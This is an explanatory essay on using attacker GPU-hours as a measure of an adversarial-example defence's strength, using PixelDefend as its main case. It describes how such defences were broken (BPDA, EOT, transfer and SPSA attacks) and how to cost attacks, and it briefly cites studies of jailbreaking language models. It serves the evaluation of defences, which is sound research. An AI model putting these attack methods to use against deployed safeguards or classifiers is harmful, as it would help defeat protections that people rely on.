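# Attacker GPU-hours as a measure of how strong an adversarial-example defence is

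## What "GPU-hours to break" means

An adversarial example is an image changed, within a fixed small bound, so that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) labels it wrongly. Some researchers who propose defences against such images cite the time an attack takes as evidence that their defence is strong. They often measure that time in hours of work by a graphics processor (GPU), the chip on which most neural networks run. Song, Nowozin and colleagues gave an early figure of this kind in *PixelDefend* (2017), for the defence of the same name. They attacked it themselves and needed about 10 hours on one NVIDIA TITAN Xp card to generate 100 attack images, which failed to fool the defence.

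The next year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke PixelDefend. Song and colleagues had found that a classifier behind PixelDefend still labelled 46% of attacked images correctly. The new attack, held to the same bound, reduced this to 9%. Athalye and colleagues give no running time for it, so the only published time is for the attack that failed. This is a problem for using attack time to measure a defence's strength.

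### The classifier, the bound and the purifier

Song and colleagues protected a ResNet, a standard kind of image network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual bound lets an attacker raise or lower each of these 3,072 values by at most 8, a change people can barely see, if at all. Papers write this bound as 8/255, or as 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and call it an ℓ∞ bound because it limits the largest change to any single value. Without protection, the ResNet labelled 92% of unaltered test images correctly, and attacks within the bound reduced its accuracy to 0%.

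That last number is a robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and bound. Without the bound it would mean little, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey.

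PixelDefend works by purification, cleaning each input before an ordinary classifier sees it. Song and colleagues hypothesised that a model of natural images would assign low probability to adversarial examples, even when they look normal to people. Their purifier uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how likely each possible value of a pixel is, given the pixels before it. Working row by row, the purifier replaces each colour value with the most probable one within 16 of the input value. The cleaned image then goes to the classifier, which needs no retraining. The classifier without the purifier is the static model. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 85%, but robust accuracy at the bound of 8 rose from 0% to 46%. It rose to 70% when the classifier had also been trained on simple adversarial examples and the purifier left images with a high estimated probability unchanged.

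### What an attacker computes

Most work on these defences assumes a white-box attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and weights and knows exactly how the defence works. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established as a general test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

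1. Add a random change, within the bound, to the original image.
2. Run the image forward through the model and compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label.
3. Run backward through the model to get the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
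5. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range.
6. Go back to step 2.

In symbols, with x for the image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the return to the permitted range:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

With a bound of 8, a colour value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the step size α is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value reaches 128 in four steps from an unperturbed start, and further upward steps leave it there.

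Steps 2 and 3 together make up one gradient evaluation, which is a forward and a backward pass through the attacked model. They take almost all the computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, and they recommend trying at least ten random starts. Running 100 steps from each of ten starts takes 1,000 gradient evaluations per image. Attack time is roughly the number of evaluations multiplied by the time each one takes. A purifier makes each evaluation take longer, whether or not it makes adversarial examples rarer.

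### Why the first attack failed

Song and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image. To get gradients, they unrolled the purifier, writing out its pixel-by-pixel decisions as one long differentiable network. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means 3,072 decisions in a row. A backward pass multiplies derivatives along the chain, and over so many links the product shrank towards zero. The attack had no gradient to follow, so after ten hours of computing its images were identical to the originals.

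This condition is called gradient masking. A defence masks its gradients when they are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues identify three causes: an operation in the defence has no derivative or a wrong one, the defence is random and a single gradient reflects a single draw, or the computation is so deep that gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, including PixelDefend, which they classed under vanishing gradients.

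Song and colleagues had other reasons for confidence. When they used a standard optimiser to make images more probable under PixelCNN, it usually made them less probable, which suggested that the landscape was too rugged for gradients to be useful. They also argued that a purifier and a classifier trained separately would rarely share a weakness. Both are reasons to expect gradient-based search to have difficulty, but neither shows that no adversarial examples exist. Song and colleagues themselves released their code and invited attacks.

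The 46% came from a transfer attack, a weaker test in which the attacker makes the adversarial image on one model and uses it against another. Here the images were made on the static model. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a defence can easily pass such a test because the attack's success depends on how similar the two models are, and a purifier makes them different. Their clearest example is a denoising defence that had won a public competition. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was 75% against images transferred from its static model, but 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together.

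### How BPDA got through

Athalye and colleagues avoided the long backward pass with a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence normally in the forward direction, but on the way back replaces the part that is hard to differentiate with a simple stand-in. For a purifier the stand-in can be very simple indeed. A purifier g should return nearly the picture it received, so g(x) ≈ x, and a function that returns its input unchanged has derivative 1. If f is the classifier, then

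∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

At each step, the attack therefore runs the full purification on the current image, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the purified image, and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image. The gradient is slightly wrong but still accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps, though BPDA often needs more steps than an attack using the exact gradient would.

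The attacker has to run the real purifier in the forward pass. If the attacker uses the stand-in in both directions, the purifier drops out of the calculation, which leaves a transfer attack computed on the static model. Athalye and colleagues found this version completely ineffective against PixelDefend. With the purifier in the forward pass, their attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 95% on unaltered images to 9%.

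Uesato and colleagues got almost the same result without using the model's gradients. Their attack, SPSA, changes all the pixels at once by small random amounts, then by the opposite amounts, and compares the two losses. It averages many such comparisons to estimate which direction to move. This requires only forward passes, but many of them. On their version of PixelDefend, accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack and 10% under SPSA. They say the search takes a lot of computation and suspect that a longer one would find still more adversarial examples.

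Both groups attacked reimplementations. Athalye and colleagues substituted PixelCNN++, a related model that was available already trained, and Uesato and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based purifier. The two attacks were unrelated, but their results were within a percentage point of each other, which is hard to explain as an accident of implementation. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on the true value, because it counts an image as safe whenever one particular attack fails on it. For PixelDefend, the first upper limit was 46% and the later ones were about 10%.

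### Random defences and exact gradients

PixelDefend makes the same choices each time it sees the same image. Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add random noise to the image and then remove it in a series of steps, so two runs on the same image give different results. An attacker who follows the gradient of a single run may move the image in a direction that only helps for that run's noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step, which gives the gradient of the attacker's average loss over those draws.

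EOT multiplies the computation an attack needs by the number of random draws it takes at each step. The evaluation in *NADD* (2026), a diffusion defence, uses 20 draws. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), the attack combines BPDA with EOT and takes 20 steps with 8 draws each, or 160 complete purification runs for each recording. An attack can be feasible even when the computation looks prohibitive. One of the ICLR 2018 defences resized and padded each image at random, and its designers called an attack over the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled from that range with EOT and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

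Attackers have also become less dependent on BPDA. Exact gradients through a diffusion purifier were hard to compute largely because an ordinary backward pass must store the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of those results and recomputes the rest, which saves memory but takes more computation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) builds an attack on this technique. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages with an attack that takes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. One gradient evaluation of such a defence can involve dozens of passes through a neural network, so a count of evaluations is of little use unless the reader knows what each one runs through.

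### GPU-hours and time-to-N

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) working for one hour, or ten working for six minutes. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of attacks on purifiers, reports a successful attack that ran for two days on two A100 GPUs, which is 96 GPU-hours if both were busy throughout. For another experiment, which involved training a network to imitate the purifier, it reports about 2,000 GPU-hours. That could be six weeks on two GPUs or less than a day on a hundred.

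Attacks on separate images are independent, so an attacker with more GPUs can finish much sooner while using about the same number of GPU-hours. The steps within one attack have to run in order, which limits how short the elapsed time can be. Song and colleagues' 10 GPU-hours average six minutes per image. If their GPU attacked the images one at a time, a hundred such GPUs would have finished in six minutes, but a thousand would have been no faster.

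What a reader usually wants from "GPU-hours to break" is the cost of a stated number of successes. Call one full run of an attack on one starting image an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Time-to-N is then the number of GPU-hours an attack uses, failed attempts included, until N images have fooled the defence. If attempt i occupies g(i) processors for h(i) hours, and the Nth success comes with attempt k, then

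time-to-N = g(1)·h(1) + g(2)·h(2) + … + g(k)·h(k).

The sum includes failed attempts, so an attack that rarely succeeds has a long time-to-N even when each attempt is quick. The attack on PixelDefend used 10 GPU-hours without a single success, so that figure is not a time-to-100 by this definition. An attack that returns its input unchanged would never have reached even N = 1.

Seven things have to be fixed before a time-to-N means anything. The table sets them against what Song and colleagues state beside their figure.

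| To be fixed | Why the time depends on it | Stated with the 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Purification steps and random draws set the cost of each evaluation | PixelDefend, unrolled; classifier not named |
| Attack | Methods differ in steps needed and in cost per step | BIM, end to end; number of steps not given |
| Bound | A larger permitted change makes success easier | Not given |
| Image set | Some images are much easier to attack than others | 100 images; selection not given |
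| N | The easy images tend to fall first | No successes in 100 attempts |
| Hardware | A faster card does more work in an hour | One TITAN Xp |
| Stopping rule | It decides how long a failing attempt goes on | Not given |

The missing details about attack steps and image choice matter more than they seem to. The PixelDefend paper's general settings for BIM are ten steps at a bound of 8. If the timed attack used them, it was also far shorter than the hundreds of steps that later became normal. PixelDefend mislabels about 15% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly for an attack to count as a success. If it need not be, roughly 15 images in a random hundred would count as successes before the attack had done anything.

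The stopping rule can change both the number of successful attacks and the GPU time used. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a check on 20 pages continued the attack to 180 steps. One purifier lost a further 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost a further 15, though the small sample leaves wide uncertainty in both figures. Timing only the shorter attack on the second purifier would have meant recording some breakable pages as failures. Stopping at the first success also uses less GPU time than always completing every step, even if both approaches produce the same number of adversarial examples.

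The measure has no standard form. Papers report times per image, per batch or per test set, and some give only a total for a whole experiment. A time per batch does not convert reliably to a time per image. One version of *TARO* (2026), another diffusion defence, takes 1.38 seconds on an A100 to purify a batch of 128 images. That averages about 11 milliseconds per image, but a GPU processes a batch in parallel, so a single image sent through alone would probably take much longer. The figure is also a defence time, the time taken to clean images, and could easily be mistaken for an attack time. Song and colleagues give both attack and defence times for PixelDefend (their card purified 3.6 images a second), so the 10 hours can be restated without reference to the card.

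Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Earlier papers had each shown a new attack beating its predecessors, but they used different settings and different numbers of forward and backward passes. *AttackBench* (2024) addresses this by giving every attack the same maximum number of passes and measuring how close each comes to the best known solution. This makes the attacks comparable, but it fixes the effort in advance and so cannot yield a time-to-N.

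Researchers who time classifier training have had a shared benchmark for years. *The NVIDIA Titan V Deep Learning Deep Dive* (Oh, 2018) describes the rules of one public benchmark, DAWNBench. Entrants reported how long they took to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to at least 94% test accuracy and, separately, what that time cost on a rented cloud machine. They all used the same data and target but chose their own hardware. Papers that time attacks have no common target or set of images, so readers have to reconstruct the table above for each figure they want to compare.

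## When attack time belongs in the threat model

Before timing an attack, a researcher has to decide whether the attacker could run out of computing time. The answer belongs in the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model can limit computing just as the bound of 8/255 limits changes to the image. Without such a limit, an attack that breaks a defence in a month counts the same as one that breaks it in a minute, and GPU-hours measure only how much computing the evaluation used.

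Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying defences: to stop real attackers, to find a model's worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far machines fall short of people. Only the first involves someone who pays for computing. The other two depend on whether an adversarial example exists, not on how long it takes to find. When a defence claims to provide security, Carlini and colleagues ask that its threat model describe a realistic adversary, which allows for one with a small budget.

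### The case for a limit

In classical security, a system's work factor is the computing effort needed to breach it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) call for a similar measure for language models. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. After ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks by their return, so in this view a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile and need not stop every one.

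The argument also applies to images, but the comparison with classical security makes the defences look stronger than they are. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for any attacker to try. The two imagined language models differ by a factor of ten, which deters only attackers who think success isn't worth ten attempts.

For adversarial examples, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put time directly into the attacker's budget:

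B(p, θ, x) = ℓp(x) + θ · T(x)

Here x is the adversarial example, ℓp(x) is the size of the change to the image, T(x) is the computing time needed to produce it, and θ is the weight the attacker gives to time. Setting θ = 0 ignores time, which is the usual assumption. An attacker short of computing power might have θ = 2. Suppose one attack makes a change of 0.20 and takes 0.5 units of time, while another makes a change of 0.24 and takes 0.1. The first attack is better with θ = 0 because its change is smaller. With θ = 2, the second is better because ℓp(x) + θT(x) is 0.44, compared with 1.20 for the first.

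Sheatsley and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume attackers have unlimited computing, because an attack that takes days is of little use in a real-time setting. They recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 variants, ran each for 1,000 iterations, and ranked them with θ, the weight given to computing time, set between 0 and 2. Some attacks needed prohibitively large budgets when time was counted. One cause is computing the full Jacobian, the derivative of every class score with respect to every input value. For a CIFAR-10 image that means 30,720 derivatives, whereas PGD needs only the gradient of a single loss, which has 3,072.

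Whether counting time changed the ranking of attacks depended on how the change to the image was measured. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, counting time reshuffled the attacks that alter as few pixels as possible. It changed the order more gradually when the measure was the overall size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ measure, which PixelDefend's designers used, the attacks that did best with time ignored also did best at θ = 2, so an evaluator choosing among ℓ∞ attacks would have lost little by leaving time out.

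The formula has two drawbacks for judging a defence. It adds a distance to a time, so the meaning of θ depends on the units and the hardware. A card twice as fast has the same effect as halving θ. The formula also lets an attacker save time by making a more visible change, which a fixed bound on the change does not allow. With a fixed bound, it is simpler to add a cap on time, such as ten GPU-hours per image. The experiments covered only ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained on adversarial examples, not purifiers.

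### A break that took twenty hours

People can use the same reasoning to excuse a defence that an attack has already broken. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence that compresses each image, an operation with no usable derivative, and then randomly drops and shifts pixels. They tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a server with four GTX 1080 Ti cards. The attacker had to produce one particular wrong label for each photograph. BPDA combined with EOT succeeded on 7% of them, and according to the abstract, the success rate stays below 7% even after "dozens of GPU hours".

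Qiu and colleagues then tried a cruder attack, which ignores the compression, uses EOT against the random distortion alone, and tests each resulting image on the complete defence until one succeeds. After 10,000 rounds, which took 19 hours and 54 minutes, it had succeeded on 90% of the images and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8%. They concede that the attack breaks the defence but call it "not very practical", first of all because it takes too much computation.

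The paper's own figures suggest that the attack needs less time than the twenty-hour total implies, because most of that time went on the last 30 images. The attack reached 50% success by round 59, 70% by round 207 and 90% by round 7,424. At the average of 7.2 seconds a round, it would have reached 50% in about seven minutes. It probably took longer, perhaps half an hour, because the procedure stops working on an image once it succeeds, so the early rounds had more images to process. If all four cards were busy throughout, the whole run used about 80 GPU-hours, or 0.9 per success if the reported time covers all 100 images.

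Qiu and colleagues don't say which attacker would find that the attack takes too much GPU time. Their threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and restricts the change to the image, but sets no limit on time. They introduce one only after an attack has succeeded. They also discount the attack because it is unsophisticated, but this weakens their objection to the time it takes, since a better attack would presumably need less.

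They also showed that repeating the compression slows the attack. With two compressions, the attack needed 538 rounds to reach 50%, and with three it had not reached 50% after 10,000. These numbers measure how long trial and error takes, and an attack designed around the compression might slow down much less. Yeh, Yu and Lu have since made a long attack time the explicit aim of a defence.

### The case against a limit

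Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises using at least 1,000 iterations of gradient descent and claims that there is "no reasonable threat model" in which an attacker can compute 10 or 100 iterations but not 1,000. The page now carries a notice that it is out of date and refers readers to the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which makes the weaker claim that "few reasonable threat models" allow 100 iterations but not 1,000. The reason given in both versions is that a threat model must not dictate how the attacker carries out the attack.

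The word "few" makes this a narrower claim than "computing never matters", because it allows for exceptions. If 100 attack steps take six minutes, 1,000 take an hour, and the difference matters only to an attacker whose deadline falls between the two. Such a deadline would be an unlikely coincidence for an attack on a small classifier, but it is easier to imagine for one on a diffusion purifier. If each purification takes 50 network passes and the attacker averages over 20 random draws at each step, 1,000 steps require a million forward passes through the purifier's network, plus the backward passes.

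Carlini and colleagues also tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack. They intend this assumption to apply whatever the reason for studying the defence. It is compatible with a limit on the attack's running time, because an attacker can spend a year working out how to beat a defence and then have only a few seconds per image to run the attack.

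The better argument against a limit is that the defence's designers, if they choose it, may set it too low for attacks to converge. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how many each attack needed to converge, and Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. A limit of 100 would have made some of those defences look strong because the attack had not finished. A limit also gives attackers a reason to use computation more efficiently. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that much of the computation in an iterative attack is redundant from one step to the next, so an attacker facing a limit may be able to achieve the same result with less computation.

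A cap on attack compute may simply reflect the evaluator's budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks under a maximum number of forward and backward passes, which the person running the test chooses. This is a sensible way to limit the compute used in testing, but a defence that passes has only been shown to withstand these attacks up to that maximum, which a real attacker could exceed.

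### A competition with a clock

Attackers have faced strict time limits, at least in competitions. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Contestants submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack and then every defence on the results. The attackers did not know which defences they would face. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images on a machine with an NVIDIA Tesla K80. An attack scored nothing for an image it failed to finish in time.

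The organisers set the limit to contain how much computing they had to do. The final round had 156 attacks, 107 defences and 5,000 images. If every program had used its full 500 seconds, the attacks would have occupied the organisers' 100 virtual machines for about 11 hours and the defences for another 48 days. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks of a follow-up contest, say in *CAAD 2018* that the limit was meant to keep attacks computationally practical, but contestants had to obey it either way.

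Most of the leading attackers used nearly all the time they had. The top five attacks in the main track took a median of 423, 421, 497, 76 and 448 seconds per batch. The winner ran ten iterations against eight models at once. At the same pace, 100 iterations would have taken more than an hour and 1,000 nearly twelve hours. An artificial time limit had created an attacker who could run 10 iterations but not 100, which Carlini's original wording rules out.

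The 76-second attack came fourth, scoring 0.769 to the winner's 0.782. Its designers had trained a neural network in advance to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones, so during the contest they only had to run each image through it. Kurakin and colleagues point out that such a network has to be trained only once and can then produce unlimited examples with little computation for each.

The 2018 follow-up contest tightened the limit to one second per image, on a faster P100 card, and allowed larger changes to the images. Sharma and colleagues first tried the previous winner's method, cut from ten iterations to seven to fit the time, and came seventh in a development round. They then switched to a pre-trained network and doubled the size of the changes it made. This fooled the winning defence of 2017 on all 1,000 development images, compared with 69.9% for the seven-iteration attack. They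 attribute the improvement to moving the optimisation outside the time limit. If they had timed only the iterative attack, the tighter limit would have appeared to protect the defences.

Such limits can be arbitrary. Another 2018 contest, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), gave attackers 900 seconds for ten images. That is 90 seconds per image, 18 times as long as in 2017 on the same type of card. The contest also capped attackers at 1,000 queries per image and required each defence to answer within 40 milliseconds. A thousand queries would therefore take the model at most 40 seconds to answer, so an attack that spent most of its time waiting for the model would have run out of queries well before it ran out of time.

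### Four attackers

Outside competitions, attackers face different limits. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately, because merging them would hide which attacks are efficient under which threat model. GPU-hours measure total computing, which is limited for only some attackers.

A published attack time of 10 or 100 GPU-hours makes no practical difference to an attacker who needs a single image and has weeks to make it, perhaps to get one forbidden picture past a filter. One graphics card running for three weeks provides 504 GPU-hours, and the crude attack on Qiu and colleagues' defence averaged at most 0.9 GPU-hours per success. Some images are much harder than average, but an attacker who can choose between several pictures will use an easy one. The crude attack had broken a tenth of its images by round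 14.

An attacker altering a live video feed at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds for each frame. More processors would barely help, because an attack's steps run in order. The useful measurement is therefore the elapsed time of the fastest successful attack. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, suggests that a one-step attack may be the only feasible kind for computationally intensive tasks such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. The attacker can also train an attack in advance, as the competition winners did, so the slowness of an iterative attack is weak evidence of real-time safety unless someone has also tried a pre-trained one.

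GPU-hours matter most to an attacker who needs a new image for every use, such as a spammer whose pictures each get past a filter only once. At 0.9 GPU-hours each, 10,000 images would take 9,000 GPU-hours, and a defence that doubled the time per image would raise the total to 18,000. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the price of a GPU-hour and the value of each success.

Even this attacker has ways to pay less. One is to give up on difficult images. Stopping Qiu and colleagues' attack at round 59 and keeping the half that had succeeded would have cost between 0.01 and 0.04 GPU-hours per success, depending on how slow the early rounds were. Another is to train a generator. If optimising each image costs c GPU-hours, training a generator costs F and running it costs m per image, the generator is cheaper once the number of images exceeds

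F / (c − m).

If c is 0.9, m is close to zero and training takes 900 GPU-hours, that happens after 1,000 images. This assumes that the generator works against the defence, which the attacker would have to establish first.

If one perturbation works on many inputs, the average attack time per input falls towards zero as the attacker reuses it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, separates the computation needed to prepare an attack from the computation needed to carry it out. It lists universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once and adds to every input, as needing no forward or backward passes during use. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts every operation an attack performs and has the same difficulty, because an attacker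 who looks up ready-made prompts in a table appears to have used no computation. Time per image is the wrong measure for such attacks, because the defender needs to know how much computation it took to find the perturbation and how long it will keep working.

A GPU-hour figure therefore describes an attacker who must run a new attack for every image, has no generator or universal perturbation that works against the defence, and has roughly that much computing available. An attacker with much more can ignore the figure. Even for attackers who fit the description, a single total is a poor guide, because they can stop when further successes would take too much computing. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, treats attack success as a function of the attacker's resources and the computing the model uses to answer. A similar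 curve for an image defence would let each attacker and defender find the point that applies to them.

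## Counting successful images and failed attempts

To draw such a curve, an evaluator has to record how many GPU-hours each attempt used and whether it succeeded. The simplest summary of those records is the average number of GPU-hours per success.

### Cost per success

Suppose every attempt costs c GPU-hours and succeeds with probability p. The attacker pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start. The expected cost E of one success therefore satisfies

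E = c + (1 − p) · E, which gives E = c / p.

If each attempt takes six GPU-minutes and one in five succeeds, an attack takes an average of 30 GPU-minutes per success. More generally, if each attempt takes c GPU-minutes and succeeds with probability p, the expected time to reach N successes (time-to-N) is N · c / p GPU-minutes.

An evaluator with real records can divide the total GPU time, including failed attempts, by the number of successes, and doesn't need to estimate p separately. Researchers who benchmark optimisation programs use the same estimate. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) calls it average runtime. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) applies it to adversarial examples, but counts queries to the attacked model instead of GPU time.

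The estimate is noisy when N, the number of successes, is small. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed has a relative standard deviation of √((1 − p)/N) from chance alone. When successes are rare, this is about 32% for N = 10 and 10% for N = 100, so a 10% difference between two defences, each timed to 100 successes, could easily be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every attempt. This is reasonable for repeated attempts on one image from fresh random starts, but much less so for different images. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to benchmarking optimisers, pools runs on different versions of a test problem, assuming that all versions have the same distribution of runtimes. This assumption has some basis, since the versions are shifted and rotated copies of one function. Even so, *Automated Algorithm Selection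 on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017) calls the pooling "very questionable" and asks for at least five to ten runs on each version. Photographs differ from one another far more than these versions do. The attack succeeds on some at the first step, while others may have no adversarial example within the bound, in which case p is zero and no amount of computing will produce a success.

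### A ranking that depends on N

In an invented example, an evaluator has 1,000 images that two defences both classify correctly before any attack. Defence A is a static model. Each attempt takes 0.5 GPU-seconds, and the attack succeeds on 40% of the images. Defence B is slow, perhaps because it purifies each input at length. Each attempt takes 600 GPU-seconds, and the attack succeeds on every image.

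For N = 100, the attacker needs about 250 attempts on A, or 125 GPU-seconds, and 100 attempts on B, or 16.7 GPU-hours. By this measure B is 480 times stronger, although its robust accuracy is zero and A's is 60%. Each attempt on B takes 1,200 times as long as one on A, but attempts on A fail more often, which reduces the ratio to 480.

| N | Time-to-N for A | Time-to-N for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 GPU-seconds | 16.7 GPU-hours |
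| 400 | 500 GPU-seconds | 66.7 GPU-hours |
| 500 | Not reached; 400 successes after 500 GPU-seconds | 83.3 GPU-hours |
| 1,000 | Not reached; 400 successes after 500 GPU-seconds | 166.7 GPU-hours |

The ratio stays near 480 up to N = 400. The ranking reverses at N = 401 because the attack can break only 400 images on A. B's designers could truthfully publish the first row, and A's designers could truthfully publish the third.

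The two defences have also been attacked with very different amounts of computing. The 16.7 GPU-hours used on B's first 100 images would be enough for 120,000 attempts on A: one on every image, then 198 more on each of the 600 images that survived. Until someone makes those attempts, A's 60% is an upper limit based on about eight minutes of GPU time.

### Which images fall first

When the number of successes required, N, is well below the number of available images, an attacker can skip the hard ones. How much this saves depends on the order of the attacks. If the evaluator takes images one at a time in random order and finishes every attempt, the total includes failures at the rate they normally occur. If the evaluator attacks all the images in parallel and stops at the Nth success, the N successes are the images that were quickest to attack. An attacker who can guess in advance which images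 are easy gets much of the same saving without attacking the rest.

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* measures how many queries an attacker saves by choosing which images to attack first, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a classifier trained on adversarial examples. The attack, AutoZOOM, uses only the model's outputs. In random order, ten successes took 25,005 queries and a hundred took 261,883, so the number of queries per success stayed nearly constant, at about 2,500 to 2,600, as expected from c / p. In the best possible order, which can be known only after the attacks have been run, ten successes took 34 queries and a hundred took 2,002.

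A real attacker can get close to that. Querying the model once per image and then starting with the images that had the lowest attack loss reduced the queries needed for a hundred successes to 3,502. This cut the time-to-100 by a factor of 75, with no change to the attack or the defence. Sorting did little on 100 ImageNet photographs, where the first success took 32,490 queries in sorted order and 22,178 in random order. Making adversarial images on other models first and trying those on the target reduced the queries needed for a first success there from 15,046 to 28. The count of 28 excludes the computing done on the other models.

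Evaluators who publish a time-to-N should therefore state the order in which they attacked the images. The figures are easiest to compare when evaluators attack images in random order and complete each attempt.

### When an attempt stops

Most attack programs can stop as soon as an image fools the model, so successful attempts are shorter than failed ones. Let c_s be the average cost of a success and c_f that of a failure. There are (1 − p)/p failures for every success, so

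E = c_s + ((1 − p)/p) · c_f.

In the invented example, suppose successes come on average a tenth of the way through an attempt. The GPU time per success drops from 600 to 60 seconds for B, but only from 1.25 to 0.80 seconds for A, because 0.75 seconds of A's time goes on failed attempts, which still run to the end. The ratio between the defences falls from 480 to 75, although only a setting in the attack program has changed.

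When successes are rare, failed attempts account for almost all of the computation per success, so the figure depends heavily on when the attack gives up on an image. In one experiment in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, an attack on a robust MNIST classifier gave up on an image after 4,000 queries. It succeeded on 5.5% of images and used 69,275 queries per success. That success rate means 17.2 failures per success, which account for about 68,700 of those queries. Doubling the limit would nearly double the published figure unless it also produced many more successes, but the classifier would be no stronger. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that an optimiser's measured runtime can depend heavily on the rule for ending a failed run.

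Restarting failed attempts does not remove this dependence. *COCO* (2016), a companion paper on the same benchmark, notes that restarts raise the success rate but generally leave the assessment unchanged, because the additional successes take longer. That holds if every problem is solvable, but on an image with no adversarial example, restarts only add GPU-hours.

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence, stops early on each image that an attack defeats, so later attacks run only on the images that have survived so far. *Adversarial Frontiers* lists the average number of forward and backward passes it uses per image for 30 classifiers. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the held-out classifiers range from 192 passes, for a model with a robust accuracy of zero, to 6,691, for one with 67.8%. A straight line of 190 passes plus 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy fits the ℓ∞ figures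 closely. This implies that an image that survives all four attacks uses nearly 9,800 passes, about fifty times the average for an image that doesn't. Average attack time measured this way therefore adds little information beyond robust accuracy.

### Failed attempts as censored observations

An attempt that reaches its time limit without success still shows that breaking the image, if it can be broken at all, takes longer than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. These observations are common in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

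Leaving out the 600 failed attempts on Defence A would lower the average from 1.25 to 0.5 GPU-seconds per success. Recording each failed attempt as a success at the time limit would also give 0.5, and would wrongly count 600 unbroken images as broken. The 100 images from PixelDefend's first attack are all censored, so no average time per success can be calculated from them.

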